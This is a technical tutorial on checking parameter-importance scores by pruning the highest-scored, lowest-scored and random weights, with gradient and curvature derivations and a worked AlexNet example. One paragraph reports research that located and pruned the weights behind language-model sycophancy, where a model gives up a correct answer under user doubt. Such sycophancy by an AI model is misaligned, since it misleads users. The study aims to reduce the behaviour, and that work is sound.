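# Testing Parameter-Importance Scores by Pruning the Highest-Scored, Lowest-Scored and Random Weights

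## What an importance score claims and why it needs a test

An importance score is a number meant to show how much a neural network's performance depends on a particular weight. Researchers have computed such scores since the late 1980s, under names such as relevance, saliency and sensitivity, and were still proposing new ones in 2026. Nearly all of these scores are estimates, so a weight with a high score may matter very little. The usual way to check is to delete weights and see whether performance falls when the scores predict it will.

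### Weights, layers and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its output. For example, with inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.5, the sum is 1.1. Setting the first weight to zero changes the sum to −0.5, which also changes every later calculation that uses this unit's output. Weights are also called parameters, though strictly that term includes the constants that units add to their sums. The distinction rarely matters for importance scores.

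The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer takes the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the answer. In an image classifier, the answer is one class from a fixed list ("cat", "truck"). In a large language model, it is a prediction of the next word or piece of a word.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them using examples whose right answers are known. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes slightly. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient is 2. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradients and repeats, often many thousands of times. Backpropagation makes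 this practical by working backwards from the last layer to compute the gradients of all the weights in one pass, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network once.

Test accuracy is the share of examples that a trained network gets right among examples held back from training, since a network can memorise the ones it trained on. Accuracy and loss usually move together, but the loss changes whenever the network becomes more or less confident in an answer, while accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. A weight can therefore affect the loss without affecting accuracy, so a score that estimates changes in loss may not match the results of a test that measures changes in accuracy.

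Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero, so that nothing passes along those connections. Engineers usually prune to make a network smaller or faster. To test importance scores, researchers instead prune to damage the network deliberately and learn what the removed weights contributed.

### What people do with the scores

Importance scores were first used to decide what to delete. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted smaller networks for reading handwritten digits, partly for speed and partly because a network with too many weights for its training data does badly on new examples. Someone simplifying a polynomial can drop the highest powers first, because smooth curves are more plausible, but there is no similar rule for choosing which weights to delete from a neural network. So they scored every weight, deleted some of the lowest-scored, retrained the rest and repeated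 the cycle. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to whole filters, the groups of weights that an image network uses to detect one pattern across a picture. People who prune to make a network smaller rely on the bottom of the ranking, and the order at the top hardly matters as long as nothing vital has a low score.

Scores can also identify weights to protect. A network that learns one task and then trains on another tends to lose the first, because the new training overwrites weights that the old task needed. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation as a remedy. While the network learns the new task, the method adds a penalty to the loss for every weight that moves. The penalty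 is the squared distance from the weight's old value, multiplied by the weight's importance to the old task. Penalizing every weight equally would also preserve the old task, but it would leave the network too little freedom to learn the new one. The method therefore depends on scores that correctly identify which weights the old task needs.

*Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2023) leaves the loss function unchanged and shrinks the updates to important weights. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a weight that scores 0.9 receives a tenth of its usual gradient. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models and computes the scores by dividing the credit for a predicted word among the weights, layer by layer.

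This kind of protection is still unusual in language models. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) explains that keeping a statistic for every weight is impractical when there are billions of them, and that many developers now train only small add-on modules, which protects most of the original network anyway. *MSSR* (2026), which instead replays old examples during new training, raises another concern, that protecting weights requires reliable importance estimates for billions of them.

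Other researchers use scores to find where in a network an ability is stored. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) further trained the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's language model LLaMA-2 on text in six languages. They added up each weight's scores across the languages and treated the highest-scored weights as a candidate region for general linguistic ability. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses separate scores for Chinese, English and French to estimate which weights matter for each language.

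*Weight Patching* (2026) gives a good reason to study a network's weights, even though it is easier to watch which parts are active. A component can look decisive because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier in the network, even when the ability lies mainly in another component's weights. The method therefore copies selected weights from a specialised model into an ordinary one and checks whether the ordinary model then shows signs of the ability. Doing this exhaustively at a fine grain would take too much computation, so this method too uses a gradient-based estimate to screen the weights.

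*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) uses importance scores to make a model forget designated data, choose which layers to edit when correcting a fact, and decide which weights to store at higher precision.

An independent check matters most when importance scores are used to map a model's abilities, because a bad score may then go unnoticed. An engineer who prunes the wrong weights sees accuracy drop and can undo the change, and someone who protects the wrong weights can at least retest the old task. But if the only evidence that a region handles Russian is that its weights scored highly on Russian text, a faulty score produces a faulty map that looks as convincing as a correct one.

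### An estimate in place of a measurement

Importance can be measured directly, rather than estimated, by removing part of a network and measuring how the error changes. Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* does this for units instead of single weights, defining a unit's relevance as the difference between the network's error without the unit and its error with it. Le Cun and colleagues similarly define a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective when that weight is deleted.

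Testing every weight directly takes too much computation. Each weight needs its own trial, which means setting it to zero, running the network on a whole set of examples, recording the result and restoring the weight. The digit reader in *Optimal Brain Damage* had 2,578 weights and about 9,300 training examples, so one round of trials would have meant running the network about 24 million times, which its designers called "prohibitively laborious". Computers are far faster now, but networks have also grown. For a model with 7 billion weights, at an optimistic one second per trial, testing them one at a time would take more than two hundred years.

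Even that would cover only single deletions. Two weights may be redundant, so that the network can lose either one without harm but not both. A complete test would have to cover combinations, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 weights from just 100. Molchanov and colleagues were able to try every combination only within one small layer, and they describe doing so as impractical for anything larger.

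The size of a weight is easy to look up but is a poor guide to importance on its own, as Mozer and Smolensky explain. A unit with large outgoing weights may have no effect because the effects of those weights cancel out. The units it feeds may already be so close to their maximum output that extra input changes nothing. Or its own output may barely vary from one example to the next, so a constant could replace it.

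Gradients capture some of this, because they depend on what the rest of the network does with a weight's contribution, and backpropagation computes them for every weight at once. Most modern scores therefore start from gradients, often by multiplying each weight's gradient by its value. This can still take substantial computation. The multilingual lesion work sums gradients over an entire extra round of training for each language, though that is far less computation than running one trial per weight.

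A gradient gives a less direct measure of a weight's importance than deletion does, because it describes the effect of changing the weight slightly, and deletion can be a large change. The estimate is reasonable if the effect grows in proportion to the change, but it can be badly wrong if the effect levels off or reverses. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of language models that drive behaviour, calls gradients "a *local* proxy, not causal necessity". It notes that later layers may offset the effect of a part that looked influential, and that large changes may not follow the pattern of small ones. It also reports that researchers in this area typically follow up a gradient ranking by intervening on the highly ranked parts.

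Datta and colleagues sort importance scores into three families, based on the size of weights, on gradients, and on curvature (how the gradient changes as a weight moves). Different formulas can rank the same weights differently, and those rankings can't all be right about what happens when weights are deleted. Choosing between them requires a test that doesn't depend on the formulas.

### The three-way comparison

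Pruning many weights at once makes an importance score practical to test. A researcher scores the weights of a trained network and makes three copies of it. In one copy, the researcher sets the highest-scored weights to zero, say the top 10 per cent. The second copy loses its lowest-scored 10 per cent, and the third a random 10 per cent. Without any retraining, the researcher then runs all three on the same test examples as the intact network and compares the damage. If the score is good, highest-scored pruning should do the most damage and lowest-scored pruning the least, with random pruning in between, because a random draw includes both important and unimportant weights. Without the random copy, a collapse after highest-scored pruning might mean only that removing any tenth of this network's weights would cause one. Good performance after lowest-scored pruning might mean that almost any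 tenth could be removed without much harm. Konishi and colleagues use these three conditions, alongside an unpruned network, to check whether their score is associated with changes in performance.

Not every pruning test has all of these parts. In one validation, *ExPLAIND* (2025), a method that traces a model's behaviour to its weights and training data, keeps only the highest-scored fraction of weights, along with the whole output layer, and compares the result with an established pruning method that retrains the network as it prunes. That is a demanding standard for a score, but it tests whether the retained weights are enough to keep the network working, not whether removing them would do more harm than removing others.

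All these checks test a score's faithfulness, which is how closely the score agrees with what happens when someone changes the scored parts. Faithfulness depends on the kind of change, the measure of performance and the set of examples, so a score could be faithful for French text but useless for computer code.

The kind of change matters because scores are not used only to decide which weights to delete. Someone protecting an old task wants to know what happens if further training shifts a weight slightly, so Konishi and colleagues compute their score from gradients alone, ignoring the weight's size. If a weight is very close to zero but has a steep gradient, deleting it barely changes the network, but an ordinary training step could move it far enough to do real harm. A high score for that weight would therefore be right for protecting the old task but wrong for pruning.

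## How gradients estimate the effect of removing a weight

If every weight in a trained network except one is held fixed, the loss is a curve over the values that weight could take. Training has left the weight at some value w, and backpropagation gives the slope of the curve there. Removing the weight changes its value from w to zero, and gradient-based importance scores estimate the resulting change in loss from the curve's shape at w. They use a Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a function's value at one point from its slope and curvature at another.

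### The Taylor expansion

Write L(w) for the loss, g for the gradient and h for the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. If the weight changes by an amount d, then

L(w + d) = L(w) + g·d + ½·h·d² + terms in d³ and higher powers.

The term g·d is the change in loss if the slope stayed the same all the way. The term with h corrects for a slope that changes at a steady rate, and the higher terms correct for changes in the curvature. Deletion takes the weight to zero, so d = −w, and the change in loss is

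L(0) − L(w) = −w·g + ½·w²·h + higher terms.

A loss with a single weight shows how much the first-order and curvature terms can differ. Let L(w) = ½(w − 1.9)², which is lowest at w = 1.9, and suppose training stopped at w = 2. The gradient g is 0.1 and the curvature is 1. The first-order estimate, −w·g, is −0.2, which predicts that deleting the weight would slightly lower the loss. Deleting it actually raises the loss from 0.005 to 1.805, an increase of 1.8. The curvature term is ½ × 2² × 1 = 2, and adding it to the first-order estimate gives the exact increase, −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, because this loss has no higher-order terms.

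The gradient was correct for small steps, since moving the weight from 2 to 1.9 does lower the loss. But deletion moves the weight well past the minimum, to a point where the loss is much higher. This is a general problem with trained networks, because training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss until the gradients are small. A small gradient means that adjusting the weight further would help little, which can be true even of a weight the network cannot do without. Had training stopped at exactly 1.9, the gradient and the first-order estimate would both be zero, but deleting the weight would still raise the loss by 1.805.

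The scores can also rank weights in the wrong order. Suppose a second weight v has the value 0.5 and its loss is ½v². Its gradient is also 0.5, so multiplying weight by gradient gives 0.25, which is higher than the 0.2 for the weight above. Yet deleting v lowers the loss by 0.125.

### The main scores

Each of the common scores uses only part of the expansion. The simplest is |g|, the size of the gradient, which Konishi and colleagues use in a normalised form. This score leaves out how much deletion would change the weight.

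Multiplying a weight w by its gradient g and taking the absolute value gives |w·g|, a first-order estimate of how much the loss changes when the weight is removed. Zhang and colleagues define a weight's importance as the absolute difference in loss with and without the weight, and use |w·g| as a quick estimate of it.

Optimal Brain Damage, Le Cun and colleagues' method, keeps the curvature term instead and scores each weight by ½·h·w². The formula assumes that training has converged, so the gradient is zero; that the loss is close to quadratic, so the higher terms are negligible; and that the increase in loss from deleting several weights is the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Without the last assumption, the method would need a curvature value for every pair of weights, about 6.5 million for their small digit-recognition network. The single-weight curvatures take about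 as much computation as the gradients.

In the example above, their formula gives 2.0, and the true value is 1.8. The estimate is only about 11% too high because training had stopped close to the minimum.

Squaring the gradients is another way to estimate the curvature. A gradient for a whole dataset is an average over examples, so examples that pull a weight in opposite directions cancel out. Squaring each example's gradient before averaging prevents this and gives an estimate of the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a network's predictions depend on a weight. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the Fisher information matches a standard approximation to the curvature when the network's outputs are probabilities. So ½·w² times the average squared gradient can replace the Optimal Brain Damage score.

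Suppose the loss in the example is the average of the losses on two training examples, ½(w − 0.9)² and ½(w − 2.9)², which gives the same curve as before plus a constant. At w = 2 the two gradients are 1.1 and −0.9. They average only 0.1, but their squares average 1.01, close to the true curvature of 1. If the two losses instead had their minima at 1.8 and 2.0, the squares would average 0.02, while the curvature would still be 1. Substituting the average squared gradient for the curvature works when the scatter in the data matches the uncertainty in the network's own predictions.

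Kirkpatrick and colleagues use Fisher information without the factor w². This is correct for their purpose because their penalty already includes the squared distance a weight has moved, which takes the place of w² in the curvature term.

| Score | Value in the example (true change 1.8) | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| \|g\| | 0.1 | Size of the weight, curvature, direction of the effect |
| \|w·g\| | 0.2 | Curvature, direction of the effect |
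| Average of g² | 1.01 (examples at 0.9 and 2.9) | Size of the weight, direction of the effect |
| ½·h·w² | 2.0 | Gradient |
| \|−w·g + ½·h·w²\| | 1.8 | Higher terms, direction of the effect |

None of these scores takes account of what happens to the other weights.

### How close to zero the gradients are

Optimal Brain Damage assumes the gradient is zero because training has finished, so it drops the first-order term. Laurent and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early to keep a network from memorising its examples, so there is little reason to expect convergence. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in trained image networks, and that restoring the first-order term improved the choice of what to prune. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), a pruning method for language models, also starts by assuming a zero gradient,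 but later adds corrections for cases where the gradient is not zero.

Laurent and colleagues compared the options on three image classifiers, without retraining after pruning. They deleted the lowest-scored weights in up to 140 small rounds and recomputed the scores each time. The smallest network, a digit classifier, lost 98.85 per cent of its weights. Its error rate rose by 72 percentage points when they chose weights by size, 65 with Optimal Brain Damage, 16 with |w·g|, and 15 with gradient and curvature together. On an 18-layer network for classifying small photographs, the increases were 74, 49, 27 and 21 points, in the same order.

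|w·g| probably did so well, despite failing badly in the one-weight example, because the weights were rescored after each round of deletions. After the first round, the network is no longer at a minimum, so its gradients are no longer small. Each round also changes the network much less than deleting everything at once would. When Laurent and colleagues deleted everything in one step using Optimal Brain Damage, with no penalty on large changes, the loss diverged in all five repeat runs. All these estimates describe the loss near the current weights, and Laurent and colleagues warn that the estimates are "extremely likely to be wrong" when the change is large. The three-way comparison deletes each group in one step, so it tests the scores under this harder condition.

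Estimating the change in the network's output instead of the change in its loss also avoids the vanishing gradient. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) measures a weight's contribution by zeroing it and recording the squared change in the outputs. Multiplying the squared weight by the squared sensitivity of the outputs to that weight estimates this change. At a minimum of the loss, the outputs can still respond strongly to a weight, so this score need not shrink as training converges. However, the score doesn't distinguish changes that improve the answers from changes that make them worse.

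### Signed and absolute scores

If the first-order estimate −w·g is positive, deleting the weight should raise the loss, and if it is negative, deleting the weight should lower it. Sorting weights by this signed value therefore puts the weights whose removal should lower the loss the most at the bottom of the list. The weights whose removal should make no difference are somewhere in the middle.

Suppose five weights have scores of −6, −1, 0, 2 and 5. Pruning the lowest signed scores first removes the weight that scored −6, although the loss is more sensitive to a proportional change in that weight than in any of the others. The network improves if the gradient estimate holds as the weight shrinks to zero. But if the loss curve turns upward before then, as in the one-weight example, the network loses an important weight. Taking absolute values moves this weight to the top of the ranking and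 the weight that scored 0 to the bottom. Readers of a three-way comparison therefore need to know whether the researchers used signed or absolute scores. Datta and colleagues found that deleting weights from either end of the signed ranking made language models collapse.

Some weights make a network worse. In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) took a small network for recognising handwritten digits, deleted each of the 200 weights in its first layer, one at a time, and recorded the loss. Throughout training, about 35 per cent of the deletions lowered the loss. Optimal Brain Damage could not have identified these weights, because curvature is never negative at a minimum, so its formula predicts that every deletion will either raise the loss or leave it unchanged.

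Whether to use the signed score or its absolute value depends on the question, and one study may need both. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for the weights that lead a language model to give up a correct answer when the user doubts it. They gathered 512 examples of a model giving in and computed the signed score, because they wanted only weights whose deletion would make those responses less likely. They used absolute values to protect the model's other abilities, where a change in either direction is unwelcome. After they deleted 1,000 of several billion weights, the models gave in less often, even on questions from a dataset they had not used to choose the weights, and performed about as well as before on general tasks.

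The score also depends on whether we take the absolute value before or after averaging over examples. If a weight of 1 has a gradient of 3 on one example and −3 on another, averaging first gives a score of 0, and taking absolute values first gives 3. Shapira and colleagues take the absolute value on each example before averaging, so they still protect a weight that affects different examples in opposite ways.

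### Removing many weights together

All of the formulas above estimate the effect of deleting one weight while the others stay in place. The three-way comparison deletes many weights at once, which can have a very different effect. For example, the loss L = (1 − w₁)²(1 − w₂)² is zero when both weights are 1. Deleting either weight leaves the loss at zero, because the remaining weight keeps its own factor at zero, but deleting both raises the loss to 1.

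The gradient and curvature are zero for both weights here, so every score in the table is zero for both weights. Even deleting each weight separately and measuring the effect would not show the effect of deleting both.

The second-order expansion includes some interactions between weights. Deleting two weights together adds a cross term, w₁·w₂·h₁₂, where h₁₂ is the rate at which one weight's gradient changes as the other weight moves. For example, if L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and both weights are 1, deleting either one raises the loss by 0.5, but deleting both raises it by 2, and the cross term of 1 accounts for the difference. If instead L = ½(w₁ + w₂)² and the weights are 1 and −1, deleting either one raises the loss by 0.5, but deleting both leaves it unchanged because they were cancelling each other out. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) presents a pruning method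 that chooses weights for their combined effect, so it can remove such a pair together.

Hassibi and Stork had already objected to the missing cross terms in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. Their successor to Optimal Brain Damage, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the curvature for every pair of weights and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of pairs would have 49 quintillion entries, so later methods approximate it. *FedFit* (2026), for example, scores weights one at a time and derives a limit on the error, which grows with the strength of the interactions and the size of the deleted weights. Even the full table would not capture the interaction between the two backup weights, because their cross term is also zero. Their interaction first appears in the fourth-order term.

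Le Cun and colleagues added up the scores of the weights they deleted and compared the total with the actual rise in loss. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30 per cent of the network, and then diverged. They attributed the gap to cross terms, which the scores ignore and which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted. They deleted the lowest-scored weights first, which mostly have small values or low curvature. Highest-scored pruning starts with weights for which the predicted changes are large, so there is less reason to trust the sum there.

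Evci ranked the weights by the measured effect of deleting each one, so his experiment separates interactions between weights from errors in the estimates. Deleting the two lowest-ranked weights together lowered the loss throughout training. Deleting the lowest ten also lowered it at first, but after about 1,000 training steps it began to raise the loss, at times by more than deleting ten random weights. Each of those ten deletions would have lowered the loss on its own, so the increase must have come from deleting them together.

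Evci then ranked the weights by first- and second-order estimates instead. These worked quite well early in training and poorly towards the end, with occasional sharp spikes in the loss. When he deleted 160 of the 200 weights, ranking by the absolute value of the estimate worked much better than ranking by its signed value, and ranking by the size of the weight worked best. He suggests that weights with little effect in either direction also interact little with the rest, but he did not test this separately. The experiment covered one layer of a very small network, and his second-order formula omits the factor of ½, which doubles the curvature term. The results are better evidence about interactions than about which score is best.

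The evidence on that second point is mixed. Laurent and colleagues found weight size to be the worst of their four scores, but they rescored the network many times, whereas Evci deleted all the chosen weights at once. One-step pruning of a larger network gives a result closer to Evci's. Saikumar and Varghese (*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, 2025) tested three modern second-order methods on MobileNet, a compact image classifier, using them only to choose which weights to delete. These methods improved accuracy by at most about 2 per cent over choosing by size, and random deletion did far worse than either.

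Estimates can be accurate when the change is confined to one place. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested the first-order formula on activations, the numbers that pass between layers, in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It scaled down the activations for one piece of text at one layer and measured how much less likely the model became to give its answer. Where this had the most effect, the median drop was within about 10 per cent of the prediction. The test covered only eight worked maths problems and changed activations, not weights.

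The most thorough recent measurements of joint removal are for whole layers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) divided four language models into groups of one or two layers and tested about 53,000 pruned versions, covering every combination up to a set number of groups. It compared the loss from each joint removal with the sum of the losses from removing the same groups one at a time. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the average gap was 21 per cent of the joint loss for two groups and 50 per cent for six. In the other three models, the gap also widened with each further removal, reaching between 22 and 31 per cent at the largest number tested. Since the paper measured the single removals instead of estimating them, none of this gap comes from the Taylor approximation.

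Adding up the damage from separate removals gave an estimate that was too low or too high, depending on which layers were removed. For most layers, removing two neighbours together did more damage than the sum, and the difference shrank for layers further apart. But each model also had a few groups, usually near the input, that more than doubled its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text) when removed alone. Removing two of these together did far less damage than the sum, because the first removal had already broken the model, leaving little for the second to damage.

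## How the three-way comparison is run and read

Deleting many weights at once can do far more or far less damage than their separate scores suggest, so the damage has to be measured. The three-way comparison measures it with a few lines of code and a few runs of the network. The result depends on choices the researcher makes before pruning, such as which weights are eligible and how many to delete.

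### The procedure

1. Set aside some examples for computing the scores and different ones for measuring accuracy.
2. Compute the importance score of every weight in the trained network.
3. Decide which weights are eligible for pruning, and in particular whether to exempt the output layer.
4. Rank the eligible weights, either across the whole network or within each layer.
5. Choose one or more pruned fractions, such as 10 and 20 per cent.
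6. Make three copies of the network. Set the highest-scored weights to zero in one copy, the lowest-scored in another and a random selection in the third, deleting the same number each time.
7. Run the intact network and the three copies on the test examples, without retraining any of them.
8. Repeat everything with networks trained from different seeds, and draw several random selections for each network. (A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, so a new seed gives a network different starting weights.)

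### Scoring data

Using the same examples for scoring and testing can exaggerate the damage from pruning the highest-scored weights. Some weights may matter only for a few unusual examples that the network has memorised. A score computed on those examples will be high for these weights, and deleting them will reduce accuracy on those examples more than on new ones.

Computing the scores may not need much data. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) computed gradient scores for adapters, which are small add-on modules that developers train while leaving the original language model unchanged. It identified the 10,000 highest-scored weights using 100 maths problems, then checked how many stayed in the top 10,000 when it used fewer problems. With 10 problems, 90 to 97 per cent did, depending on the model and the score. With 50 problems, at least 97 per cent did. The highest scores were 100 to 1,000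 times the median, so a little noise rarely pushed a weight out of the top group. Scores near the bottom may be much closer together, in which case the lowest-scored group would need more examples to become stable.

Changing the kind of data made a bigger difference. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, rankings from different collections of maths problems shared only about 30 per cent of their top weights. That is about 12 times the overlap expected by chance, but still low enough that a result for one set of problems may not carry over to another, even within one subject.

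### Eligible weights and the scope of the ranking

*ExPLAIND* sensibly leaves the output layer out of its pruning test so that the network can still make predictions. The output layer usually holds a small share of the weights, so random pruning across the whole network removes few weights from it. If a score ranks that layer's weights highly, pruning the highest-scored weights can wreck the layer, and the collapse is then evidence only that a network needs its output layer. Datta and colleagues prune only the large weight matrices inside each layer of a language model, which excludes the table that turns words into numbers.

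Whether weights are ranked across the whole network or within each layer can matter just as much. Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 weights each, and the gradients in layer A are generally ten times as large as those in layer B. If the researcher ranks all the weights together by gradient size, the top 10 per cent could all come from layer A. Ranking within each layer would take 100 weights from each. A random selection of 200 would also take about 100 from each, so pruning by the global ranking differs from random pruning both in deleting weights with larger gradients and in concentrating the deletions in one layer. Either difference could cause extra damage, which is one reason to prune as many random weights from each layer as the targeted pruning removes.

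Published tests differ in whether they select weights within each matrix or across the whole model. Zhang and colleagues took the top, bottom and random 3 per cent within each weight matrix, so every matrix lost the same share in all three conditions. Datta and colleagues ranked all the model's weights together. In their 12-billion-weight model, as many as 6,665 of the roughly 24,000 selected weights were in the last layer, which holds about 2 per cent of the model. Shapira and colleagues converted each score to a percentile within its own matrix and then pooled the percentiles from all the matrices. Because a percentile records only a weight's position within its matrix, this method takes about the same share of each matrix's weights as candidates, even though it pools them.

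### Pruned fractions

All three copies may work as well as the original if the pruned fraction is too small, or be reduced to guessing if it is too large. They can only differ at fractions in between, and nobody knows in advance which fractions those are. The range can vary widely between scores and networks. Konishi and colleagues pruned 10 and 20 per cent of an image classifier, while Datta and colleagues made language models collapse by deleting at most two weights per million.

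One solution is to prune progressively and plot accuracy at every step. *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (2022) did this with whole units in a classifier for images from planetary rovers, removing the highest-ranked units first, the lowest-ranked first, or units in random order. On withheld test images, accuracy fell quickly when the highest-ranked units were removed first, while the network could lose more units before accuracy dropped if the lowest-ranked were removed first. Accuracy was still high at the end of the lowest-first curve, when only the highest-ranked units were left, which gave an extra check on the ranking.

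The three curves must meet at both ends, because pruning none or all of the eligible weights leaves no difference between the conditions. They become harder to interpret past 50 per cent pruned, where the highest-scored and lowest-scored groups begin to overlap. At 60 per cent, a fifth of all eligible weights belong to both groups.

### Testing without retraining

Retraining after pruning can hide even a very large difference between conditions. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) further trained LLaMA-2 on six languages, ranked its weights by how much they changed, and then perturbed 1 per cent of the weights. The model's perplexity on Chinese text rose to about 73,400 when they perturbed the weights that had changed least, but was 6.9 when they perturbed those that had changed most.

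The first model's perplexity fell back to 6.3 after retraining on just 2,000 samples of Chinese text, with the damaged weights free to change. The second model, whose damaged weights were frozen during retraining, reached 6.5. Comparing only the retrained models would have shown almost no difference between the two groups of weights.

Freezing the damaged weights during retraining makes recovery harder. When Zhao and colleagues froze the least-changed weights after damaging them, perplexity was still above 4,400 after retraining on 2,000 samples, and it took 50,000 samples to bring it down to 7.2. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses a similar design to compare units with large weights against randomly chosen ones. It sets the chosen units' weights to zero, holds them there and retrains everything else. This measures how well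 the rest of the network can learn to do without those units, but a network may depend heavily on a weight before retraining and still learn to replace it.

### Seeds and random draws

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if they start from different seeds, so the comparison may come out differently for each. Testing several networks shows whether the score produces a similar result across them or only in one.

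The damage from random pruning can depend heavily on which weights are drawn. Suppose a network has ten vital weights and losing any one of them ruins it. Pruning a random 10 per cent of the weights will spare all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) and ruin the network the rest of the time. The average of many draws would suggest moderate damage, although hardly any single draw would produce that. Researchers should therefore run several draws and report how widely the results vary as well as their average. When the damage is spread thinly over many thousands of weights, the results will vary much less and a few draws should be enough.

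### A worked example

Konishi and colleagues ran the comparison to check the score behind SPG, their method for learning a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. The score takes a weight's gradient g, subtracts the average gradient m in its layer and divides by the layer's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the gradients are spread:

score = |tanh((g − m) / σ)|

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and taking the absolute value of the result gives a score between 0 and 1.

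Suppose two weights in different layers both have a gradient of 0.003, and the average gradient in each layer is zero. If the standard deviation is 0.002 in the first layer and 0.02 in the second, the first weight is 1.5 standard deviations from the average and scores 0.91, while the second is 0.15 standard deviations away and scores 0.15. The score therefore measures how unusual a gradient is for its layer. Squeezing these distances into scores no higher than 1 matters when the method uses the scores to shrink updates, but it hardly matters for pruning because it keeps the weights in the same order. It does create ties among the 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of weights that scored 1 after the first task, but pruning the highest-scored 10 per cent removes all of them.

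The network was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Each dataset was a series of tasks, but the pruning test used only the first, so training on later tasks had not changed the network. CIFAR100-10 divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each, so chance accuracy is 10 per cent. TinyImageNet-10 divides 200 classes into ten tasks of 20 classes each, so chance accuracy is 5 per cent.

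The intact network's accuracy on CIFAR100-10, averaged over five seeds, was 75.5 per cent. Deleting the lowest-scored 10 per cent of weights reduced it to 73.6 per cent, deleting a random 10 per cent reduced it to 69.5, and deleting the highest-scored 10 per cent reduced it to 19.4. With 20 per cent deleted, the accuracies were 68.6, 58.3 and 10.8 respectively, the last of which is barely better than guessing.

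### Normalised damage

Accuracy figures from different datasets are hard to compare, because the networks start at different levels and chance accuracy varies. Normalised damage expresses the accuracy lost as a share of the accuracy that the network had above chance:

normalised damage = (intact accuracy − pruned accuracy) / (intact accuracy − chance accuracy)

A value of 0 means that pruning did not change accuracy, and 1 means that it reduced accuracy to chance. The value is negative if pruning improves accuracy and above 1 if the pruned network does worse than guessing.

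On CIFAR100-10, the intact network's accuracy was 65.5 points above chance. Deleting the lowest-scored 20 per cent of weights lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, so the normalised damage is 6.9 / 65.5, or about 0.11. The table gives the same calculation for every condition on both datasets.

| Weights deleted | CIFAR100-10 accuracy (%) | Normalised damage | TinyImageNet-10 accuracy (%) | Normalised damage |
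|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 0 | 46.7 | 0 |
| Lowest-scored 10% | 73.6 | 0.03 | 41.2 | 0.13 |
| Random 10% | 69.5 | 0.09 | 34.7 | 0.29 |
| Highest-scored 10% | 19.4 | 0.86 | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| Lowest-scored 20% | 68.6 | 0.11 | 36.4 | 0.25 |
| Random 20% | 58.3 | 0.26 | 20.4 | 0.63 |
| Highest-scored 20% | 10.8 | 0.99 | 5.5 | 0.99 |

Deleting the highest-scored 10 per cent of weights removed nearly all of the TinyImageNet-10 network's advantage over guessing, while the CIFAR100-10 network kept about a seventh of its advantage. The raw drop was larger on CIFAR100-10, at 56.1 points against 40.5, so raw drops alone don't show which network was damaged more. The networks differed even more under random deletion. Deleting a random fifth of the weights removed about a quarter of one network's advantage and nearly two-thirds of the other's, so each network needs its own random baseline.

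The gap in accuracy should sometimes be measured against a floor higher than chance. *Not How Many, But Which* deleted trained adapter weights in order of score and compared the result with random deletion. These weights all start at zero, so deleting all of them restores the original language model, which could already solve many of the problems. It therefore makes sense to divide the gap by the accuracy that the adapter added. For scores based on squared gradients, the largest gap between the two kinds of deletion ranged from 2.5 to 12.2 points across four tests, but as a share of the accuracy added it was much steadier, at 44 to 56 per cent. Both sets of figures are probably somewhat too high, because the paper reports the gap at whichever deleted fraction made it largest, and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to be an overestimate.

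Normalised damage becomes unreliable when the intact network performs close to chance. If a network scores 12 per cent and guessing scores 10, losing one percentage point counts as a damage of 0.5, and variation between seeds could easily produce a drop that small.

### What each pair of conditions tests

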